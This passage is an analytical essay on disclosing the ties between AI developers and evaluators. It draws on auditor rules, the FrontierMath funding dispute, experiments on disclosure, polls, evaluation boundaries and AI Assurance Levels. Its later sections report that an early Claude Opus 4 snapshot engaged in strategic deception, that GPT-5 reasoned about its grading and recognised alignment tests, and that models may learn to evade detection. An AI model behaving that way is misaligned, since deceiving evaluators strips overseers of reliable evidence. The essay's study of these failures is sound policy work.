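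### What financial auditors disclose, and to whom

Financial auditors must describe their ties to clients in writing under Rule 3526 of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Before an audit firm accepts a new client under the board's standards, it must describe every relationship with the company, or with the people who oversee its financial reporting, that a reasonable person might think affects the firm's independence. The firm must also discuss the possible effects and keep a record of the discussion. For existing clients, it must repeat this process at least once a year and also confirm in writing that it is independent.

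The disclosure goes to the client's audit committee, the group of directors that hires and oversees the auditor, and not to the public. Committee members have the time to study it and the power to act on it. They can ask about a consulting contract, for example, and hire another firm if they dislike the answer. Investors never see the disclosure, so they have to rely on the committee and on rules that ban some ties outright.

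This arrangement would do less for AI evaluations. A developer's board could already learn most of the ties from its own staff, while regulators, customers and journalists could not. A board also has less reason to object to a lenient evaluator if the harm from an unsafe system would fall mainly on outsiders. The rule's timing is more useful to copy, because a firm must describe its ties before it starts work, when the recipient can still choose another firm.

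### How the FrontierMath funding came out

*Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes OpenAI's role in FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark on which OpenAI's o3 model set a record. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems from Epoch and owned them. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement publicly. Epoch asked for permission before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but received it only ahead of the o3 announcement on 20 December.

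In November, the public and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about the arrangement. Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but had not named the company. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, at first put much of the blame on the contract. Epoch later acknowledged that the contract had not stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor.

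On 20 December, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2% of the FrontierMath problems, while no earlier model had solved more than 2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. In a new version of its paper released the same day, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". The acknowledgement did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems or had most of the solutions. A reader could easily have thought that OpenAI had paid for a test it could not see.

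The rest came out in January 2025, after an Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*). Besiroglu replied to the post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, and confirmed that OpenAI had a large share of the problems and solutions. He said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on them, and that Epoch had a separate set of problems that OpenAI had not seen. But Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said that Epoch was still developing this set. OpenAI had tested o3 itself, and Glazer believed the score but said that Epoch could not yet vouch for it.

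Epoch then disclosed in a fuller account that OpenAI would also receive the 50 problems in the separate set, though not their solutions. The economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that o3 would therefore never face a test on problems nobody at OpenAI had seen, as Glazer had promised.

The verbal promise did not settle the matter either. Commenters on LessWrong pointed out that a developer can benefit from a test without training on it, by trying successive versions of a model and keeping the changes that raise the score. An OpenAI employee denied that the company had used the problems to guide o3's development, and none of these accounts shows that it did. Gary Marcus, a prominent AI sceptic, told Fortune that people should not take OpenAI seriously unless it revealed its arrangements with Epoch and how it had used the data.

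Disclosing OpenAI's access to FrontierMath would have done more to prevent the misreading than disclosing the funding. OpenAI could have written next to the score: "We own these problems, have most of the solutions and ran this test ourselves." Readers would then have known that a high score was weaker evidence of mathematical ability than one on unseen problems. Existing templates could easily miss this access. The Audit Cards checklist has no question about whether the developer had the test in advance. ISED's guidance is that evaluators should say whether a dataset is public or private, but the accurate answer for FrontierMath, "private", would have reinforced the mistake.

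Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to speak, so a better template alone would not have been enough. Epoch would have had to refuse that condition before signing, and Besiroglu later said that Epoch should have negotiated harder. OpenAI could have permitted disclosure at any time. The mathematicians needed the information earliest, because some might have declined to write problems for a test that an AI company would own.

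Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to data before they take part, and to disclose both publicly without waiting to be asked. As of 2026, Epoch states on its FrontierMath page that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, and links to a conflict of interest statement. Our World in Data, which republishes the scores, repeats the funding disclosure and notes that OpenAI's models are among those tested.

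### Objections to fuller disclosure

The Audit Cards checklist has about 70 questions, and few people will read all the answers. The experts whom Staufer and colleagues interviewed said policymakers already lack the time and technical knowledge to read evaluation reports closely. Evaluators can largely address this problem by putting a short statement beside the result and the details elsewhere. Reuel and colleagues, for example, provide separate views for researchers and policymakers. The details can also help people who don't read them, if someone else does. The LessWrong post used the acknowledgement in Epoch's paper to work out when OpenAI's support had become public, and journalists then brought the story to a much wider audience.

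Staufer and colleagues concede that writing disclosures also takes time that a small evaluator could spend on testing. This is a stronger argument against asking for 70 answers than against asking for the few about involvement, because an evaluator already knows who paid it, when it got access and who commented on its draft.

Security is a good reason to withhold some parts of an evaluation, but it rarely justifies withholding the funder's name. ISED's list of material to withhold includes data on weapons, methods of getting around model safeguards, and test questions that developers could use for training. Facts about who was involved in an evaluation seldom fall into these categories. For sensitive material, ISED suggests giving different levels of detail to the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers show the omitted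 details to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and print its statement in the report. Readers would then have to trust that third party, so they would need to know about its ties too.

Commercial secrecy is harder to deal with, because a contract may forbid an evaluator from naming its funder. One LessWrong commenter suggested asking evaluators whether they have any undisclosed funders and letting them answer "yes", "no" or "can't reply". If every evaluator had to answer, readers could treat "can't reply" as a warning. Before December 2024, Epoch could have given that answer without naming OpenAI, unless its contract forbade even that answer.

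Disclosures also depend on the honesty of the people who make them. Staufer and colleagues accept that evaluators' declarations will often be hard to verify, but point out that other fields deal with fraud through formal scrutiny and occasional legal action. A written declaration helps with both, because misconduct is easier to prove from a false statement than from silence. Audit firms make their declarations knowing that the PCAOB may inspect their work, whereas AI evaluators face little comparable scrutiny.

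Until that changes, the best available check is to compare accounts. If developers and evaluators described their arrangement separately, readers could look for contradictions, much as Glazer's comment revealed that the separate FrontierMath problems were not ready. Comparing test results is harder, because few have a second source. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. When several organisations reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of cases. Different test settings could explain many of those gaps, so a gap is a reason to question the evaluators but doesn't prove that one of them was biased.

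## What readers do when ties are disclosed

Cain's doctoral dissertation on conflicts of interest, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, sets three conditions for disclosure to work. Readers must be able to estimate how much the tie influenced what they are reading, they must be able to correct for it, and the disclosure must not cause new problems that they fail to correct. Researchers have tested these conditions mostly on students who receive advice and on doctors who read about drug trials. The students discounted biased advice too little. The doctors' reactions ranged from a clear discount to none, and it is less obvious which doctors were right.

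### Advisers who profit from a high guess

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) ran the best-known experiment and published it under the same title as the dissertation. According to *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*, the experiment involved 146 students and six jars of coins worth between $10.01 and $27.06. Students acting as estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance, and earned more the closer their guesses were to its true value. Advisers could examine the jar closely before suggesting a value to an estimator. The experimenters rewarded some advisers when the estimator's guess was accurate and others when it was high. They told only some estimators that their adviser would profit from a high guess. To the nearest 50 cents, the averages were as follows.

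| What the adviser profited from | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16.50 | $14 |
| A high guess, not disclosed | $20 | $17 |
| A high guess, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

Estimators who knew about the conflict were more suspicious, guessing $6 below the advice on average, compared with $3 for those who didn't know. But their advisers had also raised the advice by $4, which more than offset the difference. To reach the same guess as people whose advisers wanted accuracy, the estimators would have had to guess $10 below the advice. They earned less with disclosure than without it, and the advisers earned more.

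Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why disclosure made the advice worse. An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice may exaggerate to compensate, and an adviser who knows the listener has been warned may feel less obliged to be fair. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both explanations in later experiments, some of which used house prices instead of coins. People found giving manipulative advice more acceptable once the conflict was disclosed, and recipients again failed to discount the advice enough.

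An AI evaluator has less room to exaggerate than the students in the coin-jar study, because other people can sometimes repeat its tests, but it still has discretion over how it words its conclusions and which doubts it mentions. If a report discloses that the developer reviewed the draft, the evaluator may feel less need to resist requests for softer wording. Although this extrapolates from that study, it is another reason to publish any changes the developer obtained.

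The advisers in the 2005 experiment had no reputation to protect. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran a similar experiment with coin jars in which reputation mattered. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Competition protects clients who choose their own adviser, but in AI evaluation the developer usually chooses the evaluator. An evaluator competing for work therefore has more reason to please the developer than to please the regulator or hospital manager who reads its report.

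Some experiments have found that disclosure does less harm, or even helps, when advisers face feedback, sanctions or professional norms. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that these encouraging results apply to medicine. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. AI evaluators are probably more like doctors than like the advisers in those experiments. An evaluator who hopes for continued access may sincerely believe that a worrying result is a fault in the test, so a reader who looks only for deliberate deception would miss the bias.

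### Why people discount too little

Cain's dissertation offers several explanations for the estimators' mistake. One is that most people think of a conflict of interest as corruption, in which the adviser knows the truth and hides it, when advisers are more often biased without noticing. People who think their adviser is honest may therefore see no need to discount the advice. Patients seem to reason this way. According to research that Cain cites, many accept that conflicts of interest affect doctors in general, but few can imagine one affecting their own doctor.

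People who do intend to discount find it hard to forget a number they have seen. In one demonstration, researchers asked people to add 400 to the last three digits of their phone number and treat the total as a date. They then asked whether Attila the Hun's defeat in Europe came before or after that date, and in what year it happened (it was 451). People with higher digits tended to give later years, though the digits were obviously irrelevant. Cain reports that this effect, known as anchoring, is strong even in experts and in people with a reason to avoid it.

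Readers can anchor on a reported test result even after learning of a reason to doubt it. Suppose a developer reports in a system card that its model refused 98% of dangerous requests, and adds in a note that it chose which requests to include, but gives no better figure. A customer who takes the note seriously may lower their estimate to 95%, when the model might refuse only 60% of the requests that a determined attacker would send.

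Disclosure can increase trust. A patient whose doctor discloses research funding from a drug's manufacturer may conclude that the doctor is unusually open or must know the drug well. Similarly, readers may take an evaluator's long relationship with a developer as a sign of expertise. They may be partly right, because the relationship can bring better access to the system and a better understanding of it. The same disclosure can therefore be a reason to trust a report's technical details more but its overall verdict less.

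### When disclosure adds pressure to agree

Some people follow advice that they distrust. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments on this. In the basic design, an adviser recommended the worse of two lotteries, and people then chose between them. When the adviser disclosed that he or she would gain if they took the advice, people trusted it less but felt more pressure to follow it.

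Loewenstein, Cain and Sah review this work in *The Limits of Transparency* and discuss where the pressure to follow the advice comes from. Once both sides know what the adviser stands to gain, turning down the advice also means denying the adviser that benefit. Refusing may also look like an accusation, because the adviser knows the other person was aware of the conflict.

In the 2013 experiments, the pressure fell when the disclosure came from someone other than the adviser, and when the adviser did not know that the advisee had received it. It also fell when advisees could decide in private or change their minds later.

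A customer who reads a system card alone is unlikely to feel this pressure. A board member might feel it if the evaluator, while presenting the findings in person, mentions that its contract is up for renewal. The board could avoid most of the problem by having its own staff tell members about the evaluator's ties beforehand, and by making its decision after the evaluator has left. A regulator that depends on a few evaluators for advice could do the same.

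### Doctors and industry-funded drug trials

The estimators had little to go on except the advice, but doctors who read about a drug trial can also judge its method. *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) tested how doctors combine that judgement with information about who funded the trial. The researchers gave 269 American internists summaries of invented trials of three invented drugs. They randomly assigned each trial high, medium or low rigour by changing such features as its size, blinding, dropout rate and length of follow-up. They also varied the funding statement, which named a drug company, named the government's National Institutes of Health or was absent.

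Rigour had the largest effect. The odds of a doctor being willing to prescribe the drug were about three times as high after a high-rigour trial as after a medium-rigour one. A statement of industry funding cut the odds by about a third compared with no statement, and by about half compared with NIH funding. If 50% of doctors would have prescribed the drug without a funding statement, cutting the odds by a third would lower that to about 40%. Doctors also rated the industry-funded trials as less rigorous, although the methods were the same.

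Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that doctors discounted industry-funded research to a similar degree whether its quality was high or low. This worried the researchers, who believed that rigour, not funding, should be a primary reason to trust a trial, according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012). BioCentury's *NEJM editor* (2012) reported that Jeffrey Drazen, editor of the journal that published the study, took the same view in an editorial.

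The doctors had some reason to trust a trial less when the drug's maker funded it. Oostrom traced most of the advantage that drugs had in their makers' own trials to publication bias, which a doctor can't detect from a summary of one rigorous trial. The funder's name therefore gives doctors information that the trial's method does not. The doctors also gave far more weight to rigour than to funding. It is impossible to tell whether they discounted the funded trials by the right amount, because the drugs were invented and had no true effect to compare with the doctors' beliefs.

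The doctors may also have reacted more strongly than they would in practice. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) points out that they knew the trials were not real and that the study was about funding disclosures. Anyone who knows that will look for the funding statement, which a busy doctor may skip.

Two European trials found that disclosure had a much smaller effect. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, 354 French general practitioners rated their confidence in a trial's conclusions from 0 to 10. Some saw no information about funding, some saw the funding source, and others saw both the source and the researchers' conflicts of interest. Average confidence was 0.4 points lower among doctors who saw both than among those who saw neither, a gap that chance could easily explain. The trial could not rule out a drop of about one point, so it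 is evidence against a large effect but not against a small one.

*The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* compared 206 Dutch psychiatrists who saw a statement of industry funding with 187 who did not. Average credibility was 4.64 with the statement and 4.76 without it, again no clear difference. The psychiatrists reacted much more to the trial's result, rating credibility at 5.10 when it was negative and 4.29 when it was positive.

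The study tested whether the funding statement lowered belief in positive results much more than in negative ones, and found no sign that it did. In theory the statement should have had this effect, just as readers should discount a dependent evaluator's praise more than its criticism. Perhaps the psychiatrists assumed that industry had paid for any trial with positive results, and so learned nothing new from the statement. Or they may have distrusted positive results without thinking about who paid for the trial.

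### Conflicts of interest in peer review

Experts who read a whole paper might be expected to use a disclosure better than doctors who read a summary. In *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) tested this by randomly choosing which reviewers at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* saw authors' conflict-of-interest declarations while assessing real manuscripts. The journal is the leading one in its field by impact factor, and it requires authors to declare their conflicts but hides their identities from reviewers, according to *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*.

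The declarations barely changed average quality scores, which differed between the two groups by about 0.04 points on a five-point scale. They had no clear effect even on manuscripts whose authors had declared a conflict.

The reviewers may have had good reason to ignore the declarations, if they could already judge the manuscript's quality from its text. In that case, a good methods section makes disclosure redundant, and AI evaluators should put their effort into describing their tests. Or the reviewers may not have known how much less to trust a paper because its author once received a consulting fee. If experts can't make that adjustment, a longer list of ties won't help them. The trial can't show which explanation is right, because a manuscript has no objectively correct score to compare with the reviewers' scores.

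### What helps readers adjust

Only the coin and house experiments had correct answers, so they are the best evidence that people discount too little. The medical studies could show whether readers reacted, but not whether they reacted by the right amount. The claim that doctors are too hard on industry-funded trials depends on how much one thinks funding should matter, and Oostrom's evidence suggests it should matter quite a lot.

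Kesselheim's internists could tell a strong trial from a weak one, whereas the students shown a jar of coins had no way to tell good advice from bad. But the Dutch psychiatrists and the journal reviewers, also experts, made little visible use of information about conflicts. An official who understands AI testing will therefore spot a weak test more easily than a layperson will, but may be no better at taking into account that the developer paid for it.

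Comparison with unbiased advice is more promising. In the last of their 2011 experiments, Cain and colleagues found that people corrected for bias better when they saw biased advice directly beside unbiased advice. The contrast gave them an idea of how large the bias was, which the coin-jar estimators lacked. A regulator could do the same by printing a developer's own result next to an outsider's result on the same test. Most AI results currently come from only one source, so this would require more testing as well as better presentation.

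When readers can't get a second opinion, the evaluator's record could help. Cain's dissertation describes how stock analysts, whose banks wanted business from the companies they rated, issued about six "buy" recommendations for every "sell" in the early 1990s and about 50 by the end of the decade. An investor who knew the later figure would see that a "buy" from one of these analysts meant very little. A disclosure that the analyst's bank does business with the company is a much vaguer warning. AI evaluators could publish how many of their reports supported the developer's safety claim and how many did not. A high share of favourable reports would not prove bias, since the evaluator may have tested mostly sound systems, but readers would know how common favourable reports were from that evaluator.

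It might also help to state plainly how a tie could affect the result. Readers who see only "the developer supported this evaluation" have to work out for themselves which conclusion to doubt. A clearer disclosure would be "The developer chose the tests, so this result may not hold for other kinds of attack." The experiments on doctors and reviewers mostly tested bare statements of funding, so their weak results may not apply to every kind of disclosure.

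The wording of disclosures does not help readers notice when one is missing. In laboratory versions of Grossman's sale, one player truthfully reports a product's quality or stays silent, and another guesses the quality. Guessers overestimate the quality of silent players' products, and players with poor products stay silent to take advantage of this. A hospital manager who sees no mention of funding in a report is therefore likely to think too highly of it. A standard form with a required line for funding would make the omission visible, so it would help this manager more than a rule that let evaluators decide where to mention funding.

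### Advisers who avoid conflicts to have nothing to declare

Disclosure can also work without changing what readers believe, if it persuades people to give up the tie. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) reports three experiments with real money in which advisers could accept or reject a conflict of interest. Advisers who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to reject it. Voluntary disclosure had a similar effect, because advisers without a conflict could then say so. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that people dislike being seen as biased.

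This helps explain why disclosure did harm in the coin experiment but helped in this one. The advisers with the coin jars could not get rid of their conflict, so they could respond to disclosure only by changing their advice. AI evaluators have some conflicts they can avoid and others they can't. An evaluator can sell its shares in a developer or refuse a consulting contract, and a duty to publish these ties may lead it to do so. But it can't test an unreleased model without access from the developer, even if disclosing that dependence is embarrassing.

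Cain warns that some people will find ways to fall outside a disclosure rule's technical conditions, even when doing so is costly. An evaluator that must disclose cash payments might instead accept free use of a developer's models, or receive the money through a foundation the developer funds. The tie would be as strong as before but harder for readers to see. Requiring evaluators to disclose anything of value, received directly or indirectly, can prevent some of this, but it will also produce disclosures of many trivial ties.

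The deterrent effect of disclosure deserves more weight than it usually gets in arguments about whether anyone reads disclosures. If an evaluator turns down a consulting contract because it would have to disclose the contract, its report is more reliable for every reader, including those who never see a disclosure.

### Public support for independent AI evaluation

Americans strongly favour independent checks on AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% would not. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and the same share wanted companies to publish their safety-test results. The University of Maryland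 found that 78% would let the government audit AI programs already in use and require companies to fix any problems, compared with 77% in 2024.

Other surveys cover independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are evaluators that a public authority has licensed or designated as qualified and independent. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs)*, 67% of Americans have a positive impression of the idea and 17% a negative one. Fathom is a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, so it has a reason to favour this result. It takes no corporate donations, but commitment to a policy can influence a question's wording as easily as money can. The other polls found general support for independent checks, which makes Fathom's result plausible, although none of them covered licensed private evaluators specifically.

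Fathom itself says in *New Poll* that ordinary polls tend to find easy agreement on abstract principles, so its later survey made some trade-offs explicit. According to *AI Governance*, trust and accountability remained priorities, but respondents were divided over whether products should have to pass child-safety verification before launch or be allowed to launch sooner with continued monitoring. Many people who like independent verification in principle may not want to wait for it before a product launches.

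A survey by Smith, McKenzie and Jones (2026) at Virginia State University asked more detailed questions. It was part of a study for a commission of the Virginia General Assembly, which wanted to know whether the state should develop a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs). *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* reports that respondents thought IVOs most useful where harm could be severe or hard to reverse, or where existing oversight was too weak. They rated a mixture of IVOs and other mechanisms at least as highly as IVOs alone for catching real harms. They considered technical expertise the most important condition for credible verification.

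That last answer fits the behaviour of Kesselheim's doctors, who cared more about a trial's rigour than its funding. But it shows only what people say they value. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* reports that doctors also say they discount research from conflicted sources, yet the French and Dutch trials found little sign that they do.

None of these polls measured how well people judge an evaluation. Someone who supports independent review can still mistake "tested by an outside organisation" for approval. Strong public support is a reason for legislators to act, but it doesn't show whether readers would understand the reports that followed.

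The polls suggest that some readers start out distrustful of AI companies. In the Quinnipiac survey, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 24% had some or a lot. In Verasight's survey, 43% thought that rules drafted by the industry would mainly benefit the companies, while 9% thought they would mainly protect the public. People with these views may dismiss any evaluation that a developer arranged, even a careful one, and a disclosure that the developer paid would only confirm their suspicion. The coin-jar estimators discounted their advisers' advice too little, but they had no reason to dislike the advisers before the experiment began, so the result may not hold for distrustful readers of AI evaluations.

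### How far the results apply to AI evaluations

The finding most likely to apply to AI evaluations is that people struggle to judge how much to discount advice from someone with a disclosed tie. The students struggled even though the task was simple, the adviser's motive was obvious and they were paid for accuracy. Readers of AI evaluations usually have a harder task, because a developer may have influenced the choice of tests, the evaluators' access and the wording of the report. There is little reason to expect these readers to do better than the students.

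The medical results are harder to apply to AI evaluations. Doctors share training in judging clinical trials, and trials report fairly standard features such as size and blinding. AI tests vary much more, and a legislator or customer often can't tell a rigorous one from a weak one. Such readers might rely on the funder's name more heavily than doctors do, because it is the only part of the report they understand. They might equally ignore it, as the psychiatrists did, and the existing studies don't show which is the case.

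All the experiments also showed participants the disclosure directly, in a short text or a plain statement about the adviser. A customer may see only a sentence in a news story that leaves out who paid. The effect of disclosure on the public will then depend mostly on whether and how journalists report it. Experiments on doctors may therefore show a larger effect than a published disclosure would have, even if AI customers would react the same way on reading it.

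An experiment on AI evaluations could settle much of this. Researchers could give different groups the same report, changing only whether it named the developer, a public fund or no one as the funder. Before and after reading, each person would estimate the probability that the developer's safety claim was true. The change in the odds would show how much weight that person gave the report. In the earlier example, someone who moved from 70% to 87.5% would have treated the evaluator as independent, while someone who moved from 70% to 76% would have correctly discounted the report for the evaluator's dependence. Giving some groups an unfavourable report would show whether people also discount criticism they ought to believe.

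To know which response was right, the researchers would also need evaluations whose reliability they could measure. *Annals of Emergency Medicine* has tested its reviewers on a manuscript containing deliberate errors. AI researchers could similarly build models with known flaws and have evaluators test them under different terms of payment and access. The share of flaws each group missed would show how much readers should discount its reports, much as inspectors' repeat measurements did for auditors in an experiment in Gujarat, India. Researchers could then give readers the same reports, with and without the disclosure, and compare how much they discounted them with how much they should have.

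## Keeping participation from being read as approval

Readers can still take "tested by an outside evaluator" as approval when the evaluator's ties are disclosed, because they can know who paid for a test without knowing what it found. They also need to know what the evaluator examined and concluded, and developers need to stop implying that it examined or concluded more than it did.

### The steps from "tested" to "safe"

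To conclude that a tested system is safe, a reader has to assume all of the following:

1. The evaluator reached a conclusion, and it was favourable.
2. The evaluator tested for the dangers that matter to the reader.
3. The system it tested is the one the reader will use.
4. It had enough access and time to find a danger if there was one.
5. If the tests revealed no danger, there is none.

The developer's phrase supports none of these assumptions, and each has failed in practice.

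Evaluators sometimes reach an unfavourable conclusion, or none. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) wrote in its original review, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR was criticising Anthropic's argument and did not find that the risk was high. Apollo Research examined a checkpoint (a saved version) of the same model for signs that its behaviour conflicted with its developer's intentions, but "declined to provide any formal assessment" (Apollo Research, *Scheming research*). Anthropic could truthfully have said only that two outside organisations had examined its work on Opus 4.6, and readers would not have guessed that neither had endorsed it.

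An evaluator may also have tested for something other than what the reader needs to know. When GPT-5.6 Sol was evaluated, METR mainly tested what the model could do, and Apollo tested for deception, sabotage and scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend). A hospital worried about wrong medical advice would learn almost nothing from either evaluation. Even within one field, a result may not apply widely. UK AISI found that a model's performance can vary greatly between types of cyber task, so a model that is poor at one type may still help an attacker with another.

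The tested version of a model may differ from the released one. Apollo Research tested near-final checkpoints of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, and an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. That snapshot engaged in more strategic deception than any frontier model Apollo had previously studied. The released versions of these models might have been better or worse. METR tested the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, but even an unchanged model can become riskier when a company connects it to new tools or relaxes a filter.

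*Frontier AI Auditing* calls this "configuration drift", one of four "abstraction errors" in which an auditor is right about the part it examined but wrong about the company's overall risk. In the other three, an auditor examines a company's best-behaved model and misses a riskier one, finds that components are safe separately when they are dangerous together, or approves the security of a public product when thieves could steal the underlying model from a poorly protected server.

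Readers can make similar mistakes on their own. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and by the end of the month had added appendices on two more models and a line of always-on agents. A customer could easily assume that an outside test of Astra also covered those products.

Evaluators with little time may have to rely on weaker tests. UK AISI's early methods included automated tests that took a few days, but it considered them inaccurate and unlikely to show the most a model could do. Its most thorough tests took several weeks. The model's computing budget also affects results. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a UK AISI test of simulated cyberattacks in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still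 rising at the largest budget, so that score was a lower bound on what the model could do.

No number of clean results can prove that a danger is absent. Suppose an evaluator sends a model 300 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. If the model would comply with 1% of such requests, the chance of 300 refusals would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The evaluator can therefore be reasonably confident only that the true compliance rate is below 1%, so the model could still comply with nearly 10,000 of every million dangerous requests.

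This calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same in tests as in deployment. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 reasoned about how it would be graded in 48% of samples, and that in 14% it showed awareness that its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) was being tested. Apollo Research therefore could not rule out that GPT-5 behaved better in the tests than it would in deployment, and more tests of the same kind would not remove that doubt.

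METR wrote that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less in tests, because the models may have learned to avoid detection. It thought evaluators could not tell whether this had happened from pre-release tests unless they had deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### How a bare announcement creates false security

Announcing a review without its findings can leave readers worse informed than saying nothing. If every developer invites outside tests, those with unsound safety claims do so as often as those with sound ones, so the announcement should not change a reader's belief in the claim. A reader who mistakes it for the independent evaluator's favourable report in the earlier example would raise their confidence from 70% to 87.5% for no reason. A hospital manager who believes experts have already cleared a system is also less likely to commission a test of how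 it works in the hospital.

The LessWrong post *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* says that Apollo Research could not produce meaningful results because the model was too aware of being tested, and criticises Anthropic for treating this as a procedural detail rather than a serious warning. Even so, mentioning the problem as a detail was better than writing only "tested by Apollo Research", which would have hidden it.

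Readers can learn something from a developer's announcement of an outside test if developers with something to hide refuse such tests. METR counted OpenAI's willingness to share details of internal incidents as a positive sign about its safety practices. But a developer risks little by inviting an evaluator to answer one narrow question, so readers learn less about the developer from an invitation as such tests become routine.

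### Evaluation boundaries and public statements

Kalkar and colleagues, in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, would attach every finding to an "evaluation boundary", a written description of the conditions under which it holds. The evaluator would state:

- which version of the system it assessed, with its components and connections to other software;
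- the system's purpose, its permitted and excluded uses, and where it will operate;
- who uses it, whom it may affect, and which decisions people make themselves;
- the data and outside tools that substantially influence its performance;
- the controls and human oversight that the finding covers;
- what the evaluator left out, and how that limits the conclusion.

The finding would apply to that service and not to the developer, the model family or the brand. A company that used one model both to draft emails and to screen job applicants could not use a finding about the emails to reassure applicants. If the developer released a new version, an evaluator would have to reassess it.

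Evaluators would record their plan before testing. Their reports would separate planned tests from later exploration and distinguish what passed, what failed and what the evaluators could not assess. Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid result, so that a developer cannot get a pass by withholding information. Under this rule, Apollo's decision not to assess Opus 4.6 would itself be reported as a result.

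Most readers would see only a public assurance statement, with required sections on the boundary, the overall result and the limitations. The full report would go to the company and the body that oversees evaluators, and also to a regulator or court if the company had to correct something. Kalkar and colleagues describe findings as "evidence, not verdicts", because regulators, courts, insurers and buyers would still decide what to do about them.

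The fixed sections should make omissions easier to notice, but readers could still mistake the line for the overall result for general approval. If it reads "meets requirements", a busy reader may stop there and never learn that the requirements concerned only cyberattacks. Stating that limit in the same sentence as the result would help. No one has yet tested such statements on readers, and many of the institutions that would issue and check them do not exist.

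### AI Assurance Levels

Boundaries describe what an evaluator examined, while the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in *Frontier AI Auditing* describe how confident the evaluator can be in its conclusion.

| Level | Evidence the auditor needs | What a reader may conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months of testing several versions through an API; some internal documents and interviews; the company's own statements | Standard tests found no glaring problem in this system | Dangers that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; concealment |
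| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months of work; partial access to model internals; training and testing logs; safety documents; interviews across the company | The company ran the sampled tests as described and followed its procedures in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; undisclosed training; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years of work; full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | The company has no large undisclosed training runs, and earlier conclusions still hold | Deception that corrupts the monitoring; compromised hardware |
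| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous checks by several separate teams; tamper-evident records; hardware tests; unannounced inspections | The company is complying, even if it has tried to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

At AAL-1, auditors largely accept what the company tells them, so the reader relies mostly on the company's word. At AAL-2, auditors repeat some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one in use. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are for readers who think the company might deceive its auditors, and AAL-4 is strict enough that governments might use it to verify an international treaty.

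METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol looks most like AAL-1. METR used the model through an API, with and without restrictions, could read its reasoning, and received OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It estimates, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026, it predicted that AAL-2 would become feasible by the middle of the year, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 possibly during 2027 if companies and funders invested heavily.

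These levels are easy to misread because they measure confidence in the auditor's finding, not safety. An auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a company's protections are terrible, but a customer who sees "AAL-1" on one product and "AAL-3" on another may think the second is safer. Developers should therefore include the finding wherever they print the level.

### What evaluators say about their own work

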